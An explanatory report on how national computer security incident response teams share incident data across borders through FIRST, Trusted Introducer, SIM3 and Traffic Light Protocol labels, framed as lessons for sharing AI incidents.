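# How national cyber response teams share incidents across borders, and what governments could copy for AI incidents

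## What is a national CERT, and what does it share?

A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, is a group of specialists who receive reports of attacks on computers, help the people affected and warn others who may be next. Companies, universities, banks and governments all run such teams. Most states have designated one as the national CSIRT, which coordinates the response to serious incidents at home and answers when a team abroad gets in touch. CSIRTs have exchanged reports across borders since about 1990, when some of the earliest founded a global association called FIRST. For much of that time they relied on informal contacts between people who knew one another.

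CERT, short for computer emergency response team, is the older name. It dates back to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that paralysed computers across the United States in November 1988. Within 15 days, a US defence research agency had Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center to help experts reach one another in an emergency, according to *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (Skierka, Morgus and colleagues, 2015). The university holds the trademark on "CERT", so many later teams call themselves CSIRTs and others use CIRT or "national cyber security centre", though the name is a poor guide to what a team does.

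*Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (Brownlee and Guttman, 1998) defines a CSIRT as a team that provides a secure channel for reports of suspected incidents, helps members of its constituency handle them, and shares information about them with that constituency and anyone else involved. The constituency is the people, networks and organisations that the team serves. A corporate team serves one company, while Tunisia's national team serves the whole country. In 2021, New Zealand had one team for government and critical infrastructure and another for everyone else.

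The same document defines an incident as any adverse event that compromises some aspect of computer or network security, such as an intruder reading confidential files, swapping a system program for a malicious one, or knocking a service offline. Even a failed attack can count. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Many schemes for collecting AI incidents also include near misses, which could have led to harm but did not.

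### What makes a team national

A formal mandate distinguishes a national team from other response teams. Duijnhoven, Poppink and colleagues (2021) stress in *Getting started with a national CSIRT* that the team need not be a government body; it can be an independent non-profit or part of the organisation that runs a country's internet domain. Beyond the mandate, national teams vary considerably. When the British Cabinet Office planned one, it listed 47 possible functions and prioritised four, according to *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (Morgus, Skierka and colleagues, 2015). The paper also cites two scholars who thought that perhaps the only role all national teams shared was authorised point of contact on technical matters.

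The word "response" is also a little misleading. Duijnhoven and colleagues put incident response at about 20% of a national team's activity, with the rest going to prevention, detection, outreach and information sharing. Private companies usually detect attacks on their own networks and repair the damage themselves, or hire a firm to do it. The national team mostly collects their reports, works out who else is at risk and warns them.

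That role is easy to confuse with three others. A regulator sets or enforces binding duties and can penalise those who break them. A CSIRT, on Brownlee and Guttman's account, needs no powers beyond those of an ordinary citizen, and it depends heavily on people choosing to report. Some national teams do have further powers, or sit inside an agency that has them. Germany's team, CERT-Bund, belongs to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). SecurityWeek's *Germany Sinkholes Botnet of 30,000 BadBox-Infected Devices* describes how shops in Germany had sold at least 30,000 photo frames and streaming devices with malicious software already on them. Security Affairs' *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox* reports that BSI instructed every internet provider with more than 100,000 subscribers to help cut the devices off from the criminals' servers.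 A foreign team that asks a counterpart for help therefore has to know whether the counterpart can give orders or only advice.

The police want to identify and prosecute the attacker. The response team wants to get the systems working again and make them less exposed to the next attack, and it cares who the attacker was mainly when that helps with the repair. These aims can conflict. Wiping a compromised server gets its owner back to work but may destroy evidence, and leaving it untouched for the police prolongs the harm.

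The conflict with intelligence agencies goes deeper. Many of them help to protect government networks, but some also keep vulnerabilities they have found secret to use for spying, while a response team would want them repaired. Morgus and colleagues concluded that a national team should neither belong to an intelligence or police agency nor report directly to one. If it does, companies may fear incriminating themselves, and foreign teams may fear that what they send will reach spies. The recommendation rests on a literature review, a workshop and 67 interviews, most of them with experts in the United States and Europe, so it is weaker evidence of how teams elsewhere see the matter. Morgus and colleagues also thought it likely that most national teams had some link to both kinds of agency. UN member states have since, at least on paper, kept to a voluntary norm against using response teams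 for malicious activity abroad.

### What the teams send one another

The most basic item is the incident notice, a report that something has happened, or is happening, to particular machines at a particular time. It is useful because it is specific. A recipient who learns that one IP address in its country was sending out stolen passwords on Tuesday morning can find the network concerned and get someone to investigate.

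Indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack that others can search for or block, are useful to a much wider group, including people who have not yet been attacked. Morgus and colleagues sort them into three types. Atomic indicators include internet (IP) addresses and email addresses. Computed indicators are chiefly hashes of malicious files, and a hash is a short string of characters that identifies the file. Behavioural indicators describe an attacker's habits. Computers can exchange and check the simpler types automatically. But a defender can learn little from a bare list of addresses about who is attacking, whom they have already hit or how worried to be, so somebody has to supply that context.

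Vulnerability reports concern a product rather than an event, so they need a different recipient. The vendor, the company that makes the product, is usually the one that can write a patch, the code that fixes the flaw. Until the patch exists, a detailed report helps attackers as much as defenders, which is a reason to share it with few people. Attackers can still exploit the flaw after the patch is published. Morgus and colleagues cite a 2015 Verizon study in which 99.9% of exploited vulnerabilities were exploited more than a year after they were published. National teams therefore spend much effort repeating warnings about flaws that have long had a fix.

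Teams also ask each other for advice, for analysis of unfamiliar malicious software, or for the name of the right person at a foreign network. Brownlee and Guttman distinguish these one-off requests, which any team can make to any other, from peering agreements, under which teams commit to work together and share information. After the emergency, teams share what worked in the clean-up, what went wrong, and which defences would have stopped the attack.

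All of this can embarrass or endanger the victim, and teams usually treat what they receive as confidential by default. But Brownlee and Guttman warned that if a team takes in every report and shares nothing in return, it comes to look like a "black hole" and people stop cooperating with it.

### A server in one country, infected machines in another

Suppose a company in country A finds malicious software on its computers and sends a copy to its national team, team A. The team's analysts take the program apart and see that it contacts two domain names, both of which lead to a server in country B. This is a command-and-control server, which infected computers connect to in order to download more malicious code, receive instructions and send back stolen data.

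Team A gets the registry for one of the two domain names to redirect it to a "sinkhole", a computer that replaces the criminals' server and logs every machine that tries to connect. BSI's *Reports on Malware Infections* describes this as a common technique. Normal users have no reason to visit such a domain, so a connection is strong evidence of infection. Most of the addresses in the log belong to networks in country C.

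Team A now has two messages to write. The one to team B is short and gives the server's IP address, the domain names, the times at which the server was active, the name and hash of the malicious software, and an explanation of how team A knows all this. Team A also asks team B to get the server taken offline and, if the law allows, to save a copy of its contents. A ticket number helps both sides keep track of the case.

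Team B looks up who operates the address, most likely a hosting company that rents out machines. It can ask the company to disconnect the customer. If the server belongs to an innocent business that the attackers have broken into, team B can help that business clean up. It can also bring in the police, who may want the server left running for a while to see who logs in. Team B cannot force anyone to act unless it has regulatory powers. A good reply to team A would include whatever the server's records show about further victims.

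The message to team C is mostly a long table with one row for each connection. Each row gives the time, the address of the infected machine, the port numbers (which identify the connection more exactly), the domain the machine tried to reach, and the name of the malicious software. Team C sorts the rows by network operator and sends each operator its share, because it needs the operators to reach the affected customers. BSI's *CERT-Bund-Reports* explains that CERT-Bund cannot tell which household or firm is behind an address; only the internet provider knows which customer was using it at a given moment. Many addresses pass from customer to customer, so a row without an accurate time is nearly useless. The provider then writes to the customer, who has to remove the infection. BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider* covers this step from the recipient's side.

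Team C can also send the server's address and the file's hash to its whole constituency, so that organisations can block the address and search their computers for the file. Team A will do the same in its own country.

Both messages are needed. If only team C acts, the server goes on taking control of machines elsewhere, and if only team B acts, the infected machines stay infected. The second problem occurred with Avalanche, a criminal network. After the authorities took down its infrastructure, the malicious software remained on victims' devices, and BSI warned that the criminals might regain control of them.

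Real traffic is far larger than the example suggests, and software does most of the sorting. In the second half of 2019, CERT-Bund processed 17 billion raw sinkhole records and derived from them 3.8 million "daily infections", each representing one address with one family of malicious software on one day. The number of infected machines may be different, because one machine can appear under several addresses and a whole office can share one address. The records came from sinkhole operators in various countries, and other national teams received the corresponding data for their own countries. So a private company or a non-profit often takes the role of team A.

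### Why borders matter

If the malicious software got in through a flaw in a router, the patch has to come from the manufacturer, which may be in a fourth country, D. Each government then has authority over only one part of the problem: the evidence in A, the server in B, the victims in C or the product in D.

Something like this happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Intruders broke in, and the company at first meant to keep the breach from the public and the authorities. More than a month later, a Gmail user in Iran filed a report, and Google and Mozilla, the American makers of two widely used browsers, discovered the breach. The German national team learned of a false certificate and alerted its Dutch counterpart, which was best placed to act and took over the response.

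A single case can also affect almost every country at once. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that gives national teams free data on infected and exposed machines, holds records of more than 525,000 infections with one data-stealing program, Rhadamanthys. According to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*, the infections are spread over 226 countries, a count that must include territories. No team could look up the right person in each of them from scratch. On 12 November 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had removed another program, Gootloader, from over 100 servers. In a statement that appears in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, the department credited Shadowserver with working through CSIRTs and internet providers to identify infected systems and help notify victims.

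The arrangement works only if the other country has a team to contact. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a 2025 brief by Dominioni and Hinkel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calculates the share of states in each region that had a national CSIRT as of August 2025.

| Region | States with a national CSIRT |
|---|---|
| Europe | 96% |
| Asia | 87% |
| Americas | 71% |
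| Africa | 59% |
| Oceania | 43% |

Their list has 145 names, about three-quarters of the UN's membership. Ten years earlier, Morgus and colleagues had found 89 countries on the CERT Coordination Center's list and 102 on the list kept by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. These lists use different definitions, so the growth can only be measured roughly, but it is large. The percentages are shares of states, not of people or computers. Oceania's percentage is low because only six of its 14 states have a team, but those six include Australia and New Zealand. Africa has the most states without a team, at 22.

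Being on the list shows that a team exists, but not how quickly or willingly it answers. Dominioni and Hinkel, who also interviewed national teams, found that lack of trust was a problem everywhere. If a state has no team, a foreign team can contact the network operators directly or turn to a regional body. AfricaCERT, Africa's regional forum of response teams, can step in as a last resort for networks in the area that the continent's internet address registry serves.

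## How does FIRST connect response teams, and why do they trust one another?

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, makes it easier for a team that needs help abroad to find the right counterpart and decide how much to tell it. Its members include national teams and teams from companies, universities and manufacturers. When the founders set it up, they had two recent emergencies in mind.

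### Two worms

The Morris worm of November 1988 spread partly by abusing trust between computers on the early internet, many of which let in users from certain other machines without a password. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke (2020) describe how computer scientists across the United States spent two days ringing and emailing one another to stop it. At times they wondered whether a supposed fix was a virus, or whether a caller really was from MIT. They managed because so many of them already knew and trusted one another.

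The CERT Coordination Center could not rely on friendships in the same way, because callers who did not know its staff had to trust the centre itself. Its founding director, Richard Pethia, found four people in the first week to work on it part-time, and some of the early staff had never worked in computer security. His administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, heard how colleagues were handling the calls, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

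Other American government bodies soon set up teams. According to FIRST's short history of itself, each team had its own purpose, funding and reporting rules, and they had difficulty working together across languages and time zones. This difficulty became obvious in October 1989, when the WANK worm (for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers") infected computers around the world that used DECnet, a different networking system from the internet's. Scientists at different sites analyzed the worm independently, and small errors in their work kept them from realizing they were all studying the same program. Responders later judged that they could have moved faster with a way to share findings among people they trusted.

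In 1990 the CERT Coordination Center and ten other teams formed the CERT System. Nine of the 11 were US government bodies, and the only foreign member was French. They renamed it FIRST in 1992 because the old name suggested a system centred on the CERT Coordination Center. By March 1993 it had 21 teams, five European and the rest American.

The Americans had a practical reason to want partners abroad, since hackers in other countries were attacking US networks. Two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. The computing centre that ran the Danish academic network tracked them down with help from the CERT Coordination Center and the police, and the network then got its own response team. In Australia, hackers had used computers at three universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised the country's network connection, and the universities feared for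 their research funding. The Australian government refused to pay for a response team, so the universities started one themselves on a very small budget.

### How a team joins

FIRST's admission process has 15 steps and takes about seven months (FIRST, 2023). The candidate must find two existing members to sponsor it, and FIRST suggests that it ask teams it has already worked with or teams in the same industry or region. The main sponsor, which should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation, then visits the candidate or holds a video call, but a telephone call is not enough. The sponsor looks at how the team works, what tools it has and whether it can keep information confidential. FIRST's secretariat and membership committee check the file, and then every member team receives it and can object before the board votes.

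FIRST offers sponsors a model letter that they can adapt. In it, the sponsor states that it has met and worked with the candidate, knows how it operates, and trusts it to be a good contributor. A named person signs for a named team, so everyone can see who recommended the newcomer if it turns out badly.

During the visit the sponsor also checks the candidate against 11 items from a scoring scheme, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3). Most of the 11 concern whether the team has defined the basics in writing, such as its mandate, constituency, authority and way of handling confidential reports. The team needs at least three staff members, who may be part-time, and must show that it goes out and meets other teams. But FIRST sets no minimum score for how fast a team reacts to a report from a peer or for whether peers can reach it in an emergency, so a team that is slow to answer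 can still pass.

FIRST also has a code of ethics with 12 duties. It launched the code in October 2020, when it had 539 member organisations, according to Dark Reading's *FIRST Announces Cyber-Response Ethical Guidelines* (2020). FIRST (2019) asks teams to respect requests for confidentiality whenever they can, and to tell the owner of the information at once if a law prevents it. Teams should reply to inquiries, even if only to confirm receipt. They should also supply evidence with the technical data they share, or explain why they cannot, and label guesses as guesses. Each duty is worded as a "should", so a team may set it aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. FIRST only recommends the code to candidates for membership, though it does require them to have some code of conduct.

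An older, undated flyer from FIRST lists a membership fee of $2,000 a year plus $800 to apply, with possible financial help for teams that qualify. The current fee may differ. In 2025 FIRST added associate membership for organisations that do not respond to incidents themselves but have a valid interest in the work. These members need one sponsor instead of two and pay at least $2,500 a year, or $1,000 for some non-profits (FIRST, 2024).

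FIRST's annual report for 2025 lists 834 member teams in 113 countries, up 8% in a year. FIRST (2026) instead lists 824 teams in 116 countries at the end of the same year, along with four associates and 202 liaisons, who are individuals without a vote. Both team counts are more than double the 320 that Skierka and colleagues counted in March 2015. They found few members in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and African teams had begun to join only in 2010.

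### What members get, and what FIRST cannot do

The national team that found a criminals' server in another country can look up that country's team in FIRST's directory if both are members. FIRST's list of benefits also includes mailing lists, a chat service, a wiki and access to MISP, a platform where members post attack descriptions that other members' computers can read. Full members can vote and can sponsor new teams.

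Much of FIRST's other work gives people chances to meet. In 2025 it organised or co-organised 15 events and ran more than 40 training sessions in 40 countries. Its annual conference, in Copenhagen, drew 1,056 people from 103 nations. There are also smaller technical meetings throughout the year. Volunteers work in special interest groups, which are open to outsiders, on subjects from ransomware to the date errors expected in many computer clocks between 2036 and 2038. Some groups write standards, such as the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how widely recipients may share information.

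FIRST says its members "work together voluntarily". It does not run their response to incidents. A request to take a server offline, for example, goes straight from one team to another, and FIRST cannot order the second team to act on it. Nor can FIRST make a member reveal an incident. It can suspend or expel a team, and an older version of its rules lists lack of cooperation and unpaid fees among the grounds. But expulsion is poorly suited to dealing with a team that merely keeps quiet, because other members may never learn that it had anything to share.

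Sharing incident information depends on trust between the two teams. The sender has to believe that the recipient is who it claims to be, will keep the information confidential and can use it. Before disconnecting somebody's server, the recipient has to believe that the report is accurate.

### A small community and its newcomers

Slayton and Clarke studied how responders formed such beliefs between 1989 and 2005. They used published and archival documents, papers from the people involved, and oral histories with 17 early leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia.

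At first, trust between response teams grew slowly through personal contact, at meetings and over dinner afterwards. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped set up the German academic network's response team, met Barbara Fraser of the CERT Coordination Center at an internet standards meeting in Amsterdam in July 1993, and again a month later at a FIRST conference in St Louis. Fraser soon vouched for the German team, which helped it join FIRST. Ken van Wyk, who organised FIRST's first technical colloquium, remembered that people talked more openly there because the public could not attend, and that they always went to a restaurant afterwards.

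This method favours people who live near one another or can afford to travel. FIRST held no annual conference outside the United States until 1995, and none in the eastern hemisphere until 1999. Most people at a colloquium came from nearby. Japanese teams overcame this by travelling widely. Van Wyk could not recall a colloquium, whether in Lima or Seoul, without at least half a dozen people from Japan.

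The method also breaks down as membership grows. Eleven teams form 55 pairs, and their staff can all get to know one another. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, which form 1,711 pairs. Government bodies and universities had dominated the association, but commercial teams were now the largest group, at 39% of members. A FIRST task force, which began work that year, expected companies to find it harder to cooperate because they competed with one another and had promised their customers secrecy. Outside FIRST, more and more consultants and firms offered incident response, and the older teams had no easy way to tell which were competent. In 1997 the task force wrote that maintaining trust would be "a major challenge".

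Many of the early leaders joined or founded companies, and they presumably took their contacts with them. The worry about companies faded in time, but the problem of numbers remained.

Responders first tried to build trust through written standards. In 1998, an internet standards group that Kossakowski and Fraser helped to chair produced Brownlee and Guttman's document on what a CSIRT should tell the public about itself. A handbook for new teams followed that year. Slayton and Clarke argue that written standards could not be enough, because responders could agree on how a team should behave without being confident that a particular team would do so.

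The Melissa virus soon exposed the gap. It spread worldwide from 26 March 1999, faster than any virus before it. The CERT Coordination Center received calls from Qatar, Singapore, Sweden and elsewhere, and many teams republished its advice. But when FIRST asked its members how badly the virus had hit them, it took almost four days to collect the answers and compile a global summary. Kossakowski recalled that most of the world map was blank.

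### From vouching to accreditation

European teams had meanwhile tried a central hub. EuroCERT, a pilot project that ran from 1997 to 1999, was supposed to pass messages between teams and build an overall picture. Some teams resented it as too top-down and felt it competed with their own work. Teams also disagreed about whether it should only relay messages or help with incidents as well. When its funding was about to run out, its main operator took another job and the project closed.

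A week or so later the teams met in Amsterdam and decided against a permanent centre, but they wanted a way to introduce new teams to established ones. Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, who had helped to found the Dutch academic team, designed a scheme in which an independent service would check each team against published criteria. When the umbrella body for Europe's academic networks invited bids to run the service, the only bid came from the two men's companies. The service, called Trusted Introducer, opened in September 2000. It serves TF-CSIRT, the European forum of response teams, which has met three times a year since then.

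An early version of Trusted Introducer's *TI mission statement* calls objectivity "the pre-requisite of trust". The idea is that two teams can start working together sooner if each already knows what the other does, whom it serves and how it handles secrets. Trusted Introducer now has three levels that teams can reach.

| Status | What the team must do | How it keeps the status |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Find two sponsors and get through a three-week vote without an objection | Finds sponsors again every three years |
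| Accredited | Supply detailed information and meet fixed criteria | Confirms or updates the information every four months |
| Certified | Reach a minimum SIM3 level on every item | Passes a new assessment every three years |

The lowest level, listing, still depends on teams knowing one another. TF-CSIRT's *TI Listing* explains that a single member can object to a candidate, and that a listed team that remains unaccredited must win fresh support every three years to stay in the directory. Listing is free. Accreditation takes one to four months and costs €800, then €1,200 a year, according to TF-CSIRT's *TI Accreditation*. Teams may wait before they apply. Kosovo's government team, for example, joined the list in July 2025 and became a candidate for accreditation a year later, according to GovCERT XK's *Trusted Introducer Accreditation Status* (2026).

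Much of what members pay for is keeping the team directory up to date. The OpenCSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI “Accredited” Status* (2025) requires an accredited team to report any change in its contact details or encryption keys within two weeks. A team that ignores the four-monthly check gets reminders and then formal notice. If it still does not respond, Trusted Introducer suspends it and tells all the other teams. These checks matter because a directory is of little use in an emergency if a third of the numbers are out of date. Accredited teams can also reach one another by text message and recorded telephone call if the internet fails.

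Certification uses SIM3 in full. Stikvoort wrote the original version with Kossakowski's support, and it was in use from 2008 to 2022. *SIM3 v2 interim* (Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj, 2023) updated it. The version the Open CSIRT Foundation (2019) taught has 44 items: ten on organisation, seven on staff, ten on tools and 17 on processes. An assessor scores each item from 0 to 4. For the handling of confidential reports, for example, a team with no method scores 0. If the staff know what to do but nobody has written it down, the team scores 1. A written internal procedure scores 2, and one formally approved by the head of the team scores 3. For a 4, the managers above the team must also review the procedure regularly.

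The scale measures how firmly a team has established its way of working. This is useful to outsiders because a team with written procedures will probably behave much the same next year, when different people are on duty. The scale is a poor measure of skill or honesty. A team with excellent scores could still pass a secret to its country's intelligence service, and an assessor would have no way of knowing.

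SIM3 has nevertheless spread well beyond Europe. The Open CSIRT Foundation (2021), which maintains it, lists FIRST, the International Telecommunication Union and the Organization of American States among its users. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a three-step framework (basic, intermediate and advanced) for national teams, which assess themselves and then review one another.

From the early 1990s, teams could use a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to encrypt messages and prove who had sent them. Each team has a public key, and other teams that know the owner well can sign its key to confirm that it is genuine. A team that doesn't know the owner can then accept the key if it trusts one of the signers. FIRST's 1996 conference included a party where people signed one another's keys, and by 1998 every applicant to FIRST had to supply a key. A signed key shows that a message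 came from a particular team, but not that the message is accurate.

### Training as a way to meet

European teams began planning TRANSITS, a course for new responders, in 2000, and the European Commission paid for it from 2002 to 2005. The CERT Coordination Center already had a three-day course, but many European employers would not pay for that much time, so the organisers kept TRANSITS to two days. Participants soon asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night. Andrew Cormack, who ran the British academic team, estimated that at least half of Europe's incident responders have taken the course.

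In Asia, teams built familiarity through joint exercises, in which they handle an invented incident together. Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held the first international exercise in 2004, along with internet providers from the three countries. Relations were poor at the time, and patriotic hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks over historical grievances, for instance after the Japanese prime minister visited a war shrine. Officials from the three governments did not agree until 2005 that their teams should cooperate. By 2006 the exercise included 15 teams from 13 economies.

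Exercises, courses and repeated exchanges give teams experience of how other teams behave, which an accreditation file cannot provide. A team that has sent accurate reports will probably get a quick response to its next one, and others are more likely to share secrets with it if it has kept them before. That may be why FIRST requires candidates to show that they already meet other teams, and why its model letter includes a line about having worked with the candidate.

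### Can anyone design trust?

Several of the people who built these systems doubted that a system could produce trust. At a European meeting in 2003, Cormack suggested that trust might not scale beyond regional groups. Kossakowski remembered a half-joke among FIRST members that they trusted a team only as far as they could throw its staff. Stikvoort called Trusted Introducer "a boundary condition for trust", not a way of creating it, because trust grows between individuals. His opinion deserves particular weight because his company was running the service, which gave him reason to claim more for it.

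The growth in membership, however, suggests that trust doesn't depend on every team knowing every other. Trusted Introducer had eight accredited teams at the end of 2001 and 48 in 2006, and TF-CSIRT now refers to the experience of more than 200 teams. FIRST had 59 members when its task force worried about its size, and it now has 834. If trust required every pair of teams to know each other, FIRST should have stalled long ago, because 834 teams form more than 347,000 pairs. Even the annual conference brings only a minority of members together. Just over 300 member organisations sent someone to Copenhagen in 2025, and more than half the people there had never been to a FIRST event before.

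But these figures only count teams that have passed a check, and don't show how much those teams share afterwards. A team may also join for the training, or because membership looks good to its funders; TF-CSIRT promotes certification as something to show them. And the teams that seek accreditation may be the ones that others already trusted. To separate these effects, someone would have to compare what teams shared before and after accreditation, or with accredited and unaccredited partners. Slayton and Clarke's history does not include such a comparison, and its oral histories come from early leaders, most of whom helped build these institutions. Teams that applied and failed, or never applied, might give a different account.

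Vetting helps reconcile the two views because it lets teams rely on trust that others have built in person. FIRST and Trusted Introducer both begin with sponsors, who ideally know the candidate at first hand. A newcomer to FIRST needs two teams to vouch for it, and the other 800 or so can rely on their word, the site visit and the chance to object. Under FIRST's code of ethics, trust should be "initially assumed and transitive", so a team extends some trust to a stranger on first contact and to any team its own partners trust. Vetting could not have started without personal trust and still depends on it, but a newcomer needs only two sponsors, rather than a personal relationship with every other team.

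Under transitive trust, a careless sponsor can mislead the whole membership. Checks by the committee and the other members are meant to catch this, and Trusted Introducer's demand for fresh sponsors every three years should catch some cases they miss. Even when the system works, the trust it creates is limited. Slayton and Clarke credit the formal systems with letting teams that had never met believe that each other's messages were authentic, and share information about vulnerabilities. But they found that teams still exchanged most incident data with partners they knew, and that the closest relationships were within a region.

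How well a sender needs to know the recipient depends on the harm the information could do. A list of infected machines does little harm if the recipient is unreliable, and the recipient's own constituents gain from acting on it, so a vetted stranger is good enough. An account of how intruders got into a ministry, or of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, can do great damage in the wrong hands, so a sender will want to know the recipient personally.

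Organisers can still do a lot to foster those personal relationships. EuroCERT failed when it tried to act as an intermediary between teams, while TF-CSIRT, which mainly gave them a reason to meet, has lasted for more than 25 years. The dinners, courses and exercises were planned deliberately, but they can't guarantee that people will get on or that their governments will let them talk. In July 2025, when FIRST had more members than ever, one of them recalled in its newsletter "a time when I could freely exchange information with peers worldwide".

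## How are shared reports labelled and formatted?

Even teams that trust each other completely can misunderstand what they may do with each other's reports. A team that receives a warning needs to know whether it can forward it, for example to a hospital under attack, and the sender may be unavailable to answer. Response teams use Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels, which FIRST now maintains, to show whether a report can be forwarded. Other standards cover what else recipients may do with the information and how their computers should read it.

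### A British scheme and its many versions

TLP began at the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC), a British government body that helped protect essential services. NISCC also housed the government's own CERT, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 2003). TLP's start date is less certain. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* gives 1999, but the government set up NISCC that same year, so the announcement behind the article may have merged the two events. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says incident responders had used the protocol for "nearly two decades", which points to about 2003. NISCC formed an exchange for sharing sensitive information on network security in April of that year.

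ENISA's *Good Practice Guide Network Security Information Exchanges* (2009) quotes the rules of a British exchange. Representatives labelled each piece of information they shared red, amber, green or white. If they forgot, the others treated the information as amber and the name of the organisation that supplied it as red. A company that wanted to stay anonymous could give the chair information in confidence, and the chair would brief the meeting without naming the company.

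The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) spread because people could start using it almost immediately. Thomas Millar, who co-chaired FIRST's TLP group, explained in APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) that it was meant to get small groups sharing without much negotiation. The similar schemes he knew of were government secrecy markings, which are little use for this because they restrict information to people with a security clearance. By 2013, US-CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, a leaflet from what was then the American national team, listed 14 other countries where organisations used TLP.

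But these organisations, though they used the same colours, did not always define them the same way, and AMBER caused the most trouble. Under the British wording, recipients could share AMBER information only with colleagues who needed to know it. Stikvoort (2009), in *ISTLP*, adapted the scheme for Europe's accredited teams and extended AMBER sharing to their constituencies. US-CERT kept AMBER information inside the recipient's organisation. In September 2014 it widened the definition to include other "parties who need to know", then restored the old one 33 days later, according to a timeline from US-CERT (2017). A European team could therefore pass an American AMBER report to its constituents, believing the rules allowed it, and share the report more widely than the sender had permitted.

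FIRST set up a working group in 2015 to settle on one version, and published version 1.0 on 31 August 2016. US-CERT switched to it within a month. TF-CSIRT endorsed the new text and planned to require it for accreditation. The accredited teams adopted it in May 2017.

The new AMBER label in version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* was still confusing. Its heading restricted sharing to "participants' organizations", but the text underneath also let recipients tell clients or customers who needed the information to protect themselves, so someone who read only the heading would get the wrong rule. FIRST began revising the protocol in 2020 and published version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST gives 1 January 2023 as the date version 2.0 replaced version 1.0.

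Version 2.0 of TLP renamed WHITE to CLEAR. CISA said this was partly to be more inclusive and partly because most English speakers know the phrase "cleared for publication". The new version also added AMBER+STRICT for information that must stay inside the recipient's organisation. Many people had already been adding that restriction themselves. A 2017 leaflet from Germany's BSI, *Merkblatt zum sicheren Informationsaustausch mit TLP Version 17-11*, gave "AMBER – only within the organisation" as an example.

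### Who may see what

The table gives the meaning of each label in version 2.0, with an example for each from NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol*.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | Details of a large organisation's undisclosed data breach, given to certain members of its security team in a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A report to one nationally significant organisation on a new flaw that probably affects it |
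| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A report on new malicious software, emailed to institutions in the sector it targets |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Advice on fixing a recently disclosed flaw, emailed to organisations that may have it |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice on working securely away from the office, on a public website |

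FIRST counts these as four labels because it treats AMBER+STRICT as a form of AMBER. Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* gives particular meanings to a few ordinary words in its definitions. Recipients are the people the source gives the information to, which in a meeting means those present. An organisation is a group with formal membership and common policies. Its clients are the people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from it, and a national team's clients include its constituents. A community is a much looser group of people who share goals, practices and informal trust.

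If the source of a GREEN report does not say which community may see it, recipients should assume the community is everyone who works in cyber defence. That group is very large and may be the wrong one for some subjects, such as an AI incident.

The permission to share AMBER information with clients applies in only one direction. A security firm that receives an AMBER warning may pass it to the companies it protects. But under CISA's guide, a company that receives an AMBER warning from elsewhere needs permission to show it to its security firm. Otherwise the firm could tell its other clients, they could tell theirs, and the information would soon circulate as widely as if it were GREEN. For the same reason, CISA tells government staff to relabel AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT when they forward it to constituents.

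BSI's 2017 rules, by contrast, let a network operator show AMBER information to the contractors who ran its computers, provided that they knew and followed the rules. This is easier for a small organisation, which may be unable to act on a warning until its contractor has read it. Countries' rules differ in other ways too. CISA counts constituents as clients only if they have a legal agreement with it. It also treats unlabelled remarks in conversation as CLEAR, whereas the British exchange treated them as AMBER.

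In every version, the originator, the person or team that first shares the information, chooses the label. The originator may add restrictions, which recipients must follow. A recipient who wants to share more widely needs the originator's explicit permission, even if the report arrived through someone else. Asking every time is slow, so CISA suggests that the two sides make a standing agreement or that the originator add a caveat to the report. The caveat could, for example, allow any domestic firm that provides the recipient with cybersecurity services to see it. The originator must also make sure that recipients understand the labels.

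### One report from RED to CLEAR

Suppose again that a company in country A finds malicious software on its computers, and that the software is controlled from a server in country B and has other victims in country C. This time, the intruders got in through an unknown flaw in a router.

On the first evening, the company's head of security phones two analysts at the national team, team A, and asks them to treat the call as RED. The analysts can advise the company but cannot tell their colleagues, so nobody else at the team can help them or look for other victims.

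The next morning the company relaxes the label to AMBER+STRICT, so the rest of team A can take the program apart and search the team's own data for connections to the server. On CISA's reading, the team may also use the information to protect other organisations without sharing it with them. For example, if the team runs a filter for government ministries, it could block the server's address there without telling the ministries why.

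After team A removes the company's name from the report, the company agrees to label it AMBER. Team A can then warn constituents who need to protect themselves, starting with those that use the same router. But AMBER alone does not let it tell team B or team C, because a foreign team is normally a peer rather than a client. Team A therefore asks the company for a caveat that allows sharing with both teams and the router's manufacturer. With that permission, team B can try to get the server taken offline, team C can look for infected machines, and the manufacturer can start work on a patch.

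After the company cleans up its network, it agrees that the server's address and the file's hash can be labelled GREEN. Team A can then post them to a FIRST members' mailing list, so response teams and security firms around the world can search for them. The flaw has no patch yet, so its details stay at AMBER. One document can carry both labels if it marks where each begins and ends.

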